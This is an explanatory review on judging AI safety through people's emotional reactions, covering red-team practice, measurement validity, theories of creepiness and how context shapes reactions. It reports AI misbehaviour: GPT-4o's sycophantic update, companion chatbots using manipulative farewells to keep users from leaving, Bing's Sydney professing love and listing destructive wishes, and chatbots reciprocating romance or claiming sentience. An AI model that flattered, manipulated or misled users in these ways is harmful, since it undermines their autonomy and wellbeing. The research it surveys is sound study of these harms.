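# Human emotional response as a measure of AI safety: judging whether outputs feel creepy, uncomfortable or unsafe

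## What it means to judge an AI output by how it makes people feel

Developers of AI systems mostly judge whether an output is safe by looking at what it contains, such as instructions for making a weapon, a slur, or somebody's home address. This works less well for harms that depend on the reader. The same breezy reply about moving on may suit a user whose holiday fell through and hurt one whose mother died last week. To find such harms, testers and researchers turn to emotional response, meaning what a person feels when they encounter an output, such as unease, fear, disgust, comfort or warmth. They collect these reactions with questionnaires and rating forms, convert them into scores, and sometimes consider the scores when deciding whether to release a model.

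Microsoft's AI red team is among the groups that have argued for taking such reactions seriously. Red teaming means deliberately probing a system to find harmful behaviour, before or after its release. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) explains that the practice began in computer security as testing for vulnerabilities, and that the term "AI red teaming" arrived with generative AI. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 80 such operations at Microsoft and argued that people must stay involved however much of the work is automated. They wrote that some content, in medicine for example, can only be assessed by a specialist, and that harm takes different forms in different languages and political settings. They also wrote that some questions about safety require emotional intelligence, such as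 how people might understand a response in different contexts, or a question testers ask themselves, "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?"

To answer the question about contexts, testers have to imagine readers in situations unlike their own, and they may imagine them wrongly. Testers can answer the question about discomfort from their own feelings, but a yes leaves the cause of the discomfort unexplained, and a user might not feel the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no scale or threshold for either question, so a team that uses them has to decide how to act on the answers. That decision can matter a good deal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model even though some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

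### Why these harms are harder to grade than security flaws

Microsoft's red team divides its findings into security flaws and "responsible AI" harms, meaning the generation of illegal or harmful content such as hate speech or material on violence and self-harm. One of its security cases involved a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software. An attacker could potentially reach internal resources by uploading a specially written file. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut the component off from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard traditional vulnerabilities like this one as usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to grade by severity.

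Language models produce their output partly by chance, so a tester who gets one alarming reply from a chatbot does not know how often the same prompt would produce another. No one understands the models well enough to explain the reply or to say which other prompts would have a similar effect. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful, so the team thinks grading needs a detailed policy covering a wide range of scenarios.

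Repeating a prompt helps account for chance variation in the outputs. When the team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. But repetition does not resolve disagreement about what counts as harm. If half the testers find a reply upsetting and the other half find it blunt but useful, they will probably still disagree after seeing fifty similar replies.

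The team ran into this difficulty when it examined how a chatbot answers users in distress. In conversations of several turns, testers played a user who had lost a loved one, one who wanted mental health advice, and one who expressed an intention to self-harm. None of these users was trying to attack the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into it by accident than when an attacker has worked to extract it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. Their case study gives no failure rates, but it describes guidelines that the red team was still writing with colleagues at Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines cover the information testers need to build a scenario, examples that separate acceptable from risky behaviour, and the possible harms to the user, arranged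 by severity.

Written guidelines can catch failures that a tester's discomfort would not. A tester who plays a grieving user is not grieving, and a reply can fail a user who is without making the tester uncomfortable. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. Testers can easily overlook a missing referral in a kind, fluent reply unless a written guideline requires one.

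### Three relations between feeling and harm

Suppose that a tester does feel uncomfortable. What follows depends on how the feeling relates to harm, and there are three possibilities.

The feeling can itself be the harm. Someone humiliated by a chatbot has already suffered, even if nothing else comes of it. This is psychosocial harm, meaning damage to a person's mental state, wellbeing or relationships. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems about bad encounters with chatbots. One participant called a reply borderline offensive and wrote that it "caused me to feel bad about myself even further". Another had asked for techniques to reduce anxiety and grew more anxious when the chatbot refused without properly explaining why. In about half of the 290 incidents analysed, participants said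 the experience interfered with their daily activities. The effects lasted a few weeks in 28% of cases and up to a year or more in 8%.

Chandra and colleagues included only people who had already had a negative experience, so these figures don't measure how common such harm is. They are more useful for telling harm from irritation. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which classifies AI harms using social media commentary, distinguishes psychological distress from "superficial software annoyance". How long a feeling lasts and how it affects daily life seem a workable way to separate the two.

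In other cases the feeling is evidence of a separate harm. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a farewell. Some received a plain goodbye. The others received a manipulative reply taken from real apps, such as one in which the chatbot pretends to grab the user by the arm and refuses to let go. One participant answered, "Sorry that's a little creepy". The harm in the manipulative replies is the attempt to override a decision the user has already made, and unease is a sign of it.

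Discomfort is an unreliable sign, though. The researchers classified by hand 250 conversations in which participants had written back. Of those who got the arm-grabbing reply, 32.6% expressed discomfort or pushed back, compared with 4.1% of those whom the chatbot had merely told that it wanted to say one more thing before they left. Yet the milder message kept people longest, for an average of 98 seconds after their farewell, compared with 63 seconds for the arm-grabbing reply and 16 for a plain goodbye. A tester relying on discomfort alone would have tended to catch the cruder tactic and miss the more effective one. The percentages also leave out people who left without replying, some of whom may have been the most put off.

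The feeling may also have nothing to do with harm. Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a family dinner and winces because the uncle in it has seven fingers. The picture leaves nobody worse off, though a company might well want to know about the reaction because it could affect whether people like the product.

These cases call for different measurements. When the feeling is itself the harm, researchers need the people affected, or people much like them, to report how bad it was and how long it lasted, because a tester's guess is a poor substitute. When the feeling serves as evidence, researchers need a separate record to compare it with, such as the log De Freitas and colleagues kept of how long people stayed. Without one, they can't tell how often people are manipulated without feeling uneasy, or feel uneasy when there is no manipulation. To find out whether a feeling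 is unrelated to harm, researchers have to ask about each separately. If a rating form has only one question, whether an output is "bad", the seven-fingered uncle may get the same score as a humiliating reply.

A single output can also fit more than one category. In a Reddit discussion after the farewell experiment, one participant wrote that the chatbot reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left. For that person, the reply may have been both a sign of manipulation and painful in itself.

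### Constructs, raters and a bathroom scale

Humiliation, unease and harm are constructs, which researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) name "causing its users to feel harmed" as one impact that an evaluation of an AI system might cover. They recommend the procedure that social scientists use for concepts such as ideology or democracy, in which researchers define the concept explicitly, work out which observable signs go with it, and only then design the form or scoring rule. For text that demeans social groups, the signs might include comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and people could count how often each comparison occurs. Creepiness needs the same treatment because it combines unease about something that may or may not be a threat with doubt about how to respond, and asking only whether an output was unpleasant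 would miss most of that.

The people who fill in such forms are called raters, and researchers pay or recruit them to judge outputs against set questions. Raters typically receive outputs that someone else has picked, while red teamers look for bad outputs themselves, though one person may do both jobs. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how members of Microsoft's red team and outside vendors wrote and graded several hundred pairs of prompts and responses, marking some true or false and others on a five-point scale. The team wanted the grades to check its LLM judges, language models that score outputs in place of human raters. These judges had sometimes flagged harmless responses that sounded dangerous, and had let harmful ones through when they came with disclaimers and polite words.

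The choice of raters matters. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, and crowdworkers. Sociolinguists can identify the linguistic patterns, and group members can draw on their own experience. Crowdworkers are probably the cheapest but may need more training.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures what its user wants to capture. If a bathroom scale always reads five kilos too high, a man who weighs 70 kilos will see 75 every time he steps on it. The scale has high reliability but poor validity, because its readings are consistent but wrong. Another scale might show him 67, then 74, then 69. Its readings are not consistently too high or too low, but he would be unwise to trust any single one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines LLM judges, treats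 systematic errors as a problem of validity and random errors as a problem of reliability.

Some statisticians use the words more strictly. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, part of a statistics textbook, calls a scale that reads too high biased but still valid, because weight is the right thing to measure. The stricter usage helps separate two problems with rating forms. Raters may mark every output a point too harshly, which is bias, or the form may capture surprise when its designers wanted to measure harm, which makes it invalid.

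Agreement among raters is a matter of reliability. Ten people who dislike clowns will agree that a picture of a clown is unsettling, but their agreement doesn't show whether the picture is harmful. One person's reactions can also change over time. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes the risk of compassion fatigue, a decline in compassionate feeling caused by the job, among red teamers who face a continual stream of new harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to have mental health support and be able to step away when they need to. They recommend this for the testers' sake, but it may also protect the measurements, since a tester whose reactions have dulled could pass an output they would once have found alarming.

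Unlike a scale, a rater can be either the measuring instrument or the thing measured. When the feeling is the harm, the rating measures the output's effect on that rater, so two raters who report different feelings may both be right. When the feeling serves as evidence about the output, the rater is the instrument, and a difference between two raters suggests that at least one of them has misread the output.

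Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check a measurement against, so researchers have to argue for validity from indirect evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) of all kinds for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Among the articles that defined their subject, nearly half used a contested definition. The reviewers gave "harmlessness" as one example of a contested term.

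## Why some AI responses feel creepy

Four explanations of what makes something creepy have supporters. Their proponents mostly had strange men, robots and mannequins in mind, so each explanation has to be extended somewhat to cover a plain-text reply, which has no face or body.

A conversation from February 2023 is a good test of all four. *What Is Creepiness, and What Makes ChatGPT Creepy?* (Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, 2024) recounts how Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked at length with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. When Roose asked about its wants, the chatbot wrote that its name was really Sydney and that it was in love with him. He answered that he was happily married. The chatbot disagreed and added that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day. When he changed the subject to films, it asked which ones he would like to watch with it.

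Roose also asked the chatbot about the dark wishes of its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of ourselves that we hide. The chatbot began to list destructive acts, including hacking and spreading propaganda. Then the list vanished, and the chatbot apologized for not knowing how to discuss the topic. Roose wrote that the conversation left him "deeply unsettled" and that he had trouble sleeping, even though he knew the program was only guessing at suitable answers. Microsoft soon limited the length of chats, mainly because exchanges like this one tended to happen after long conversations.

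### Uncertainty about a threat

McAndrew and Koehnke (2016), in *On the nature of creepiness*, argue that people feel creeped out when they can't tell whether there is anything to fear, or what sort of harm to expect. A mugger with a gun is terrifying, but few people would call him creepy, because his victim knows what the danger is. When an odd stranger has done nothing openly threatening, running away would be rude and staying might be dangerous, so people freeze. McAndrew and Koehnke think the feeling evolved to keep us watchful when a threat is unclear. Mistaking a stray cat in a dark alley for an attacker does much less harm than the opposite mistake might, so a feeling that evolved this way will arise too often. If they are right, a tester's unease about AI responses should include plenty of false alarms even when it is working as it should.

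Their evidence is an online survey of 1,341 people, about three-quarters of them women, recruited mainly through Facebook, campus emails and a psychology website. Participants imagined that a trusted friend had just met someone "creepy", then rated from 1 to 5 how likely that person was to show each of 44 behaviours and physical features. They also rated the creepiness of 21 occupations, named two creepy hobbies and said how much they agreed with 15 statements about creepy people.

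Most participants (95.3%) thought a creepy person was more likely to be a man. They rated clowns the creepiest workers (3.71), just ahead of taxidermists, and meteorologists the least creepy (1.53). The creepiest behaviour was watching the friend before approaching (4.55). Participants agreed strongly that creepy people made them uncomfortable because they could not predict what those people would do (4.33). They tended not to think that creepy people had bad intentions (2.74), which fits the idea that the threat may not exist.

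The survey supports the theory less strongly than these numbers suggest. It recorded beliefs about an imaginary person, and McAndrew and Koehnke didn't vary how certain people were of a threat to see whether their unease changed. Someone can also be unpredictable and still clearly be a threat. A mugger's victim, for example, could say that they can't predict what he will do. The average answer to a statement about understanding a creepy person's intentions was 2.96, almost exactly neutral. This doesn't show that understanding someone makes them less creepy, although McAndrew and Koehnke interpreted it that way.

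On this account, a text reply should feel creepy when it hints at harm without making clear what the harm is or whether it is coming. Some items on the list of creepy features carry over easily to chat, though physical ones such as greasy hair and bulging eyes do not. One that does is relentlessly steering a conversation towards one topic, as Sydney did by returning to the subject of love. Another is making it nearly impossible to leave without appearing rude, as in the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested in which the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm.

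This explanation fits the vanishing list well, since Roose couldn't know whether the list had anything to do with what the software might do. It fits the declaration of love less well, because a search engine can't physically pursue anyone, and it is hard to say what else Roose might have feared from the declaration.

### Machines that seem to feel

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) argue that people judge minds by their agency, the capacity to plan and act, and their experience, the capacity to feel and sense. People grant machines some agency but expect them to have no experience. Gray and Wegner think a machine that appears to feel is unsettling because it breaks that expectation.

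In their first experiment, 120 people recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, and others saw it from behind, with only wires and electrical parts visible. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy, though not very uneasy. They averaged 1.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.32 for the others. They also rated the robot as more able to feel pain and fear, but no more able to plan. In a statistical analysis, the feelings people perceived in the robot accounted for at least part of their unease.

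The second experiment is closer to the case of a chatbot because it didn't involve a face. Forty-five people each read one of three descriptions of a fictional supercomputer. Unease averaged 1.22 when the computer was described only as very powerful, 1.36 when it was described as able to plan ahead and act independently, and 3.27 when it was described as able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. A third experiment tested the reverse, using a photograph of a man. Readers found him more unsettling when the caption described him as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than when it described him as unable to plan or make goals (1.98) or as quite normal (1.88).

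The supercomputer results fit poorly with McAndrew and Koehnke's explanation. A machine that carries out its own plans seems more likely to pose a vague threat than one that feels hunger, yet it hardly bothered anybody. They could reply that the description gave no hint of a hidden or hostile plan. The sample was also small, with roughly 15 readers per version, and readers were told in the questionnaire that the computer had feelings, whereas chatbot users can rely only on what the chatbot says about itself.

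Gray and Wegner wrote a decade before ChatGPT that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving. Their theory implies that people are likely to feel uneasy when an AI convincingly claims to have feelings, even if the claim is kind, but it gives no reason to expect unease at a merely competent reply. Sydney's declaration of love to Roose is such a claim. Roose did not believe that the program loved him, so for the theory to fit this case, a passing impression that the program has feelings must be enough to cause unease, even without belief.

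Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler later tested whether characters can unsettle people without looking strange or saying anything strange. According to ZME Science, all participants watched the same emotional dialogue between two characters but were told different things about who was speaking. Those who thought two computers were conversing on their own found the scene eeriest. It bothered viewers much less if they thought that humans controlled the characters or that the computers were following a script.

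Other work has found limits to the theory. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reviews a meta-analysis by the uncanny valley researcher Karl MacDorman, who found that a machine's physical appearance often has more effect on how eerie it seems than a description of its feelings. When people could see the machine, the description had a negligible effect. MacDorman still thought that appearing to have a mind was important for AI without a body, and most people encounter chatbots in that form.

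People can also be attracted to a chatbot that seems to have a mind. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 users, all of whom treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These are extreme cases, and people who recoiled early would not have produced such logs. But the messages that kept Roose awake are of the same general kind as those that drew these users in, so seeming to have feelings can't be enough by itself to make a reply creepy.

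### The uncanny valley, with and without a face

Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist, proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the likeness is nearly complete. At that point the robots seem eerie and liking drops sharply, then recovers as the likeness becomes complete. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley. His proposal describes when the eerie feeling arises, but not why. Gray and Wegner's experiments were one attempt to explain the cause.

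In 2012, Gray and Wegner described the support for the uncanny valley as mixed. Pooled results have since confirmed that the effect exists, but its causes and the shape of the curve remain in dispute. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) tested nine classes of theory by having 136 people rate ten kinds of picture, not all of them of people, for eeriness and coldness. The results favoured configural processing, the perception of how parts fit together as a whole. For example, a face might look eerie because its eyes are slightly too far apart. This explanation doesn't require the viewer to perceive a mind in the picture, and Gray and Wegner themselves mention that monkeys show the effect.

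Specialists disagree about whether text can provoke the uncanny reaction. In National Geographic's *The uncanny valley, explained*, MacDorman calls the response to a badly animated baby visceral and automatic, but says that unease at a chatbot involves thought and deliberation, which puts it outside Mori's theory. Another researcher, Ratajczyk, thinks any artificial agent can provoke the reaction. He cites a study in which plain text chatbots seemed less creepy than ones with a human-like avatar. That finding shows that an avatar adds to the unease, which both researchers could accept.

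If MacDorman is right, the uncanny valley doesn't apply to text replies. On Ratajczyk's view, almost-human text should be worse than both plainly mechanical and fully human text. *The Uncanny Valley*, an MIT thesis, looked for this dip by having sixty participants chat with a GPT-4 bot prompted to fall into the valley, a bot prompted to converse like a human, or an actual human. The first bot scored lowest for likeability, perceived intelligence and human-likeness. The thesis interprets this as an uncanny valley in text, but the least-liked bot was also rated the least human, so showing a dip would require comparing it with a more mechanical bot, which the experiment didn't include. The three scores also don't measure eeriness.

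Some users are disturbed by replies that seem too robotic. *When AI feels more human*, an interview study of Turkish ChatGPT users, recorded 41 such reports. One user said that even when ChatGPT wrote that it understood, "I can still feel the coldness of those words". The researchers claim only that this resembles the uncanny valley. Sydney's prose was not cold or clumsy, so Roose's conversation with it fits the uncanny valley only if its conduct was slightly off, like that of a person who falls in love within an hour and doesn't notice the other person pulling away.

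### Trouble reading another mind

With the horror scholar Mathias Clasen, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen tried to fix the first explanation. Plenty of uncertain threats aren't creepy, such as a footbridge that may not hold, a furious dog that may clear its fence, or a stranger's cough that may be infectious. A stranger who coughs carelessly into other people's faces is creepy, because one starts to wonder what he is thinking and what else he might do. They concluded that creepiness requires a particular kind of ambiguity, in which another being seems threateningly unpredictable because its mind is hard to understand.

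This account covers clowns, whose make-up hides their expressions, and people who stare, whose motives are unclear. It can also explain Gray and Wegner's results, because a man who feels no pain or fear is hard to understand, and so is a computer that feels hunger. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen therefore treats the uncanny valley as a special case of creepiness.

The chatbot stories that people share as creepy tend to follow a pattern: a chatbot that ordinarily denies having a mental life seems to reveal one under the right questioning. A Reddit user asked ChatGPT for a two-sentence horror story that would frighten an AI, and received one about an AI waiting in dread for its own deletion. Michael Bromley, a software engineer, asked for a diary entry by a chatbot whose directives had just been reversed, and the entry wished for humanity's downfall. The reply reads like a confession even though Bromley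 supplied the premise.

Sydney fits this pattern best. The chatbot said it had a secret, revealed a hidden name, and produced a list that disappeared while Roose was reading it. On this view, a text reply should feel creepy when it suggests a mind whose motives the reader can't make out. A frank, harmless statement of feeling should bother people less, and here the view differs from Gray and Wegner's.

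People may suspect hidden motives in the company behind a device as well as in the device itself. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen cites a woman who was kissing her boyfriend on the couch when his phone announced, "and you thought I wasn't listening". *Creepy Technology* (Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues, 2021), which presents a questionnaire on the subject, also discusses "implied malice". The theory is harder to test if the puzzling motives can be either the chatbot's or its maker's, because few creepy replies would then contradict it. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen also worked from exchanges that people had already called creepy, so he could not say how many equally mysterious replies did not bother their readers.

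He expects ChatGPT to seem less creepy, and perhaps less enticing, as OpenAI curbs its talk of feelings, since Bing's chatbot won much of its early attention by being so expressive. Microsoft's limit on chat length doesn't help to choose among the explanations, because a shorter conversation leaves less time for hints of danger, professions of love and secret names alike.

### Where the predictions part

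The four accounts are easier to tell apart with a few invented replies than with Sydney. The table lists the reaction to expect under each account from a user reading plain text, using Ratajczyk's broad sense of the uncanny valley.

| Reply | Uncertain threat | Apparent feeling | Uncanny valley | Unreadable mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed you today." | Little unease | Unease | Little, if the wording sounds natural | Little, unless the user wonders what it wants |
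| "I moved tomorrow's meeting. You'll see why." | Unease | Little unease | Little unease | Unease |
| "I am sorry your mother has finished being alive." | Little unease | Little unease | Unease | Perhaps some |
| "These two pills may be dangerous together. I can't tell." | Unease | Little unease | Little unease | Little unease |

Like the footbridge example, the reply about the pills would worry most people, but hardly anyone would find it creepy. This is evidence against the simplest form of the first account. The reply about the meeting matters more as chatbots gain the ability to act on a user's behalf. Gray and Wegner's supercomputer experiment suggests that people don't find independent action unsettling in the abstract, but the computer's actions didn't affect the participants' own lives.

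Researchers have studied the first kind of reply most. Jang and colleagues had 193 Korean university students complete a short session with an AI counsellor called Cure, choosing their own lines from prewritten options. Some students saw Cure pictured as a faceless robotic device, and others saw a photograph of a woman. Cure also disclosed different amounts. On academic stress, one version said that many people struggle with high expectations, another said that students it had counselled felt overwhelmed, and a third said that it had felt overwhelmed itself.

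With the robotic picture, intimacy on a seven-point scale rose from 3.25 to 4.21 when Cure passed on other students' feelings, then fell to 3.45 when it claimed the feelings as its own. With the woman's photograph, it rose at both steps, from 2.90 to 3.35 to 4.11. Students did not judge the deeper disclosures to be more inappropriate, so inappropriateness doesn't seem to explain the fall. Jang and colleagues think the claim contradicted students' expectation that machines don't feel, as Gray and Wegner would predict.

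Two features of the experiment weaken that reading. The middle version differed from the last in whose feelings Cure described as well as in how deep those feelings were. The researchers also did not measure eeriness or discomfort, so the students may have found the robotic Cure silly or dishonest rather than eerie. No student saw Cure without a picture, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an ordinary text chatbot.

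How a speaker is labelled can matter as much as how it looks. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 people, using a text version of a procedure designed to make strangers friends quickly. The replies came from either humans or a language model. In emotional exchanges, the model created more closeness than the humans did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human, so its wording evidently didn't prevent warmth.

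A chatbot can still feel creepy when it is passed off as human. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes studies in which chatbots that impersonated a real person could seem eerie even when they were empathetic and social, while chatbots that openly said they ran on a language model did not. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's account explains this more easily than Gray and Wegner's, because concealment makes people wonder about motive. Bing's chatbot was openly a chatbot, but it told Roose that it had been keeping its real name from him.

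A chatbot that claims to have feelings may also affect people differently from one that is only warm in manner. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of a chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone, varying response times and instructions to be warm and empathetic. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the most mechanical version, but no more conscious. In an earlier experiment with 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% rated a chatbot as conscious after talking with it for about four minutes on harmless topics. Yet when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, 32.1% mentioned the flow of conversation and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many participants probably rated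 the chatbot as conscious without meaning much by it, since Gray and Wegner's account would predict a good deal of alarm if three-quarters of them really believed it could feel.

The content of a reply may do more than its tone to make it feel creepy. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which people judged how likely a chatbot was to be conscious from samples of its conversation. Ratings were higher when the chatbot expressed emotion or reflected on its own thinking, and lower when it displayed knowledge. Sydney showed a lot of emotion and self-reflection when it talked about its shadow self. The chatbot in *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction* may have done the same, as one participant wrote that for a moment they had felt they were "talking to a being" and that this had scared them.

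People often dislike human-like text because it seems wordy or misleading, even when it doesn't feel creepy. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured human-like tone in more than 400,000 examples from datasets of user preferences and everyday use, and found that people tended to prefer less of it. In a smaller user study, participants thought that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies wordier and less informative. They also found phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" potentially misleading, since a language model can't imagine a feeling. Creepiness and these more practical objections can also occur together. One participant quoted in *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) called human-like text "creepy and less helpful", though another found it "more friendly and relatable".

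## How context changes the reaction to the same output

The same question can seem kind or creepy depending on the setting. "How is your back today?" is kind from a physiotherapist, but it could be creepy from a chatbot that has only helped someone plan holidays, because the person would wonder how it knew about their back.

How a person reacts to an output depends on what they expected, who else receives the information, who seems to be speaking, and what state they are in. Several experiments have compared reactions when the speaker is labeled differently. For the other three factors, researchers have relied more on people's own accounts, which are richer but make it harder to tell what caused a reaction.

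### What the person expected

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, helps explain why the question about the back might be unwelcome. On this view, the norms of the setting where someone shared information still apply when it is passed on. A patient who tells a doctor about their drinking expects the doctor to inform a specialist if necessary, but not the patient's employer. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on the kind of information, the social setting, the recipient, and the terms on which the recipient gets it.

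Language models raise a further problem because they can work out things the user never told them. For example, if someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a model can make a plausible guess about their job and how they get on with their manager, even though they described neither.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users guesses of this kind about themselves. The researchers' tool read up to 100 of each person's recent conversations and drew inferences about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the tool added others it had scored as especially sensitive, for a total of 215 across all participants. Participants rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that each inference felt like a violation of their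 personal boundaries, that it was unexpected, and that they were comfortable with the system having made it.

Comfort averaged 4.82 for the 82 inferences that participants rated low on both intrusiveness and surprise. It averaged 3.17 for the 12 they rated intrusive but unsurprising, and 1.74 for the 23 they rated intrusive and surprising. The researchers call this last group the "creepy corner".

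The effect of intrusiveness is partly built into the questions, since people who say an inference violated their boundaries will rarely say they were comfortable with it. The effect of surprise is more informative. Among intrusive inferences, comfort was about 1.4 points lower when the inference was also unexpected. But that comparison includes only 35 inferences, and the researchers didn't control how surprising each one was, so the most surprising inferences may also have been the most painful.

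The interviews give some evidence that surprise itself matters. When an inference felt creepy, participants objected less to its content than to how the system could have made it, and 15 of the 18 raised this concern. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She had not realised that anyone could infer this from her earlier conversations, though she did not think it was wrong. This fits Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's idea that creepiness comes from a mind we can't read, because a person who can't see how a system reached one conclusion can't tell what else it has concluded.

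Most of the time, however, participants were curious rather than distressed. After rating all their inferences, they also rated their emotions, again on a five-point scale. "Interested" averaged 4.33, "afraid" 1.72 and "upset" 1.67. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 gave a low comfort rating to at least one inference. One of them reported both interest and distress. She attributed the distress to a single inference, about persevering through caregiving and heavy coursework, which brought back memories of that time. A company that looked only at the average comfort rating, about 4 out of 5, would miss reactions like hers.

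The averages may also be more positive than the public's would be. The participants were mostly young and knew a lot about AI, and people who object strongly to being profiled were probably less likely to share their chats. Participants also saw the inferences as a list in a research session, and they might react differently if a chatbot brought up the same inference in the middle of a conversation about dinner.

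Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences they considered accurate, as well as 22 they considered inaccurate. The accurate ones included one about legal records connected with gender identity and another about unpublished research. Some participants thought an inference didn't belong in the setting where they used ChatGPT. One, who used it mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Another had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting for business, and ChatGPT recorded an interest in acting. In each case the person had typed the source material willingly, but for a different purpose.

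### Who else receives the information

Monteiro and colleagues also asked participants how comfortable they would be if different parties used each inference. Comfort averaged 3.75 if the AI platform used it to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose relevant advertisements, and 2.34 if outside tools used it when acting on the person's behalf. The inferences were the same in all three questions, so their content can't explain the differences. Even the nine participants who were most concerned about privacy averaged 3.56 for the platform.

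Participants explained that they had chosen to use the platform and got something in return, but had made no such agreement with advertisers. Some feared that companies would exploit their vulnerabilities, such as a health condition. Participants were less comfortable with inferences about relationships than with inferences about interests, whether the platform or advertisers used them. Average comfort with the platform's use was 3.11 for relationships and 4.17 for interests, compared with 2.09 and 2.89 for advertisers' use.

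These answers don't show whether people object to the recipient or to the use, because each question paired one recipient with one purpose. One participant found advertisements less intrusive than a chatbot that quietly adjusted how it talked to them, and said of the chatbot, "I think that's when it gets creepy." The low score for third-party tools is also hard to interpret, because about half the participants found the idea too abstract to separate from advertising, and one asked during the survey what the term meant.

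Chatbot testers usually can't tell from a reply who will receive the user's information. A user may enjoy a thoughtful answer about their insomnia but feel differently about it a week later, when they start seeing mattress advertisements.

### Who seems to be speaking

If people are uneasy because they don't know how a chatbot works, an explanation might help. *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence* (Xu, Bradford and Garg, 2023) tested this with 914 people recruited online. Everyone watched the same three text chats between a user called Casey and a partner called Neo. In one, they discuss the beach until Neo writes that it loves seeing things through Casey's eyes, that it can see what Casey sees, and that they are very close "all the time".

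The researchers introduced Neo to some participants as Casey's "AI friend" and to others as a chatbot app. Half of each group also read an explanation of how Neo had learned to mimic human conversation from patterns in a huge amount of text, and how it used what Casey told it. All participants then used a four-point scale with no neutral option to rate how far they agreed with seven statements about creepiness, such as that Neo's behaviour freaked them out.

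Without the explanation, creepiness averaged 2.63 for both the AI friend and the app. With it, the average was 2.46 for the friend and 2.56 for the app. The difference was statistically significant, but the explanation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores. Besides describing Neo's training, the explanation included assurances that Neo did not record medical information or track the location of Casey's phone. Two of the seven statements were about Neo watching Casey or stalking Casey's information, so these assurances may have lowered the scores as much as the account of how Neo worked.

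The participants were also unusual in that more than half said they worked in computing or AI. Those who said they knew more about AI found Neo much creepier, but they also liked it more and thought it more socially intelligent. Some of them may simply have tended to pick high numbers, which would make a small effect harder to measure.

A fifth group believed that Neo was a human friend whom Casey had met in a chatroom. Their average creepiness rating was the highest, at 2.65, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant overall. Under Gray and Wegner's theory, a machine that speaks of love and closeness should cause more unease than a person who does. The groups may not have differed clearly because a person who claims to see through someone's eyes sounds like a stalker, while a chatbot that does so may only seem to be malfunctioning.

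Whether people feel "heard", meaning understood, validated and valued, depends partly on who they think is speaking. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe an emotionally difficult situation. Each participant received a reply from either Bing's chatbot or a person and was told, sometimes falsely, which of the two had written it. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. A later paper, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, notes that when the labels were accurate, the two sources made people feel equally heard. The chatbot's better wording and the negative effect of the AI label seem to have roughly cancelled out.

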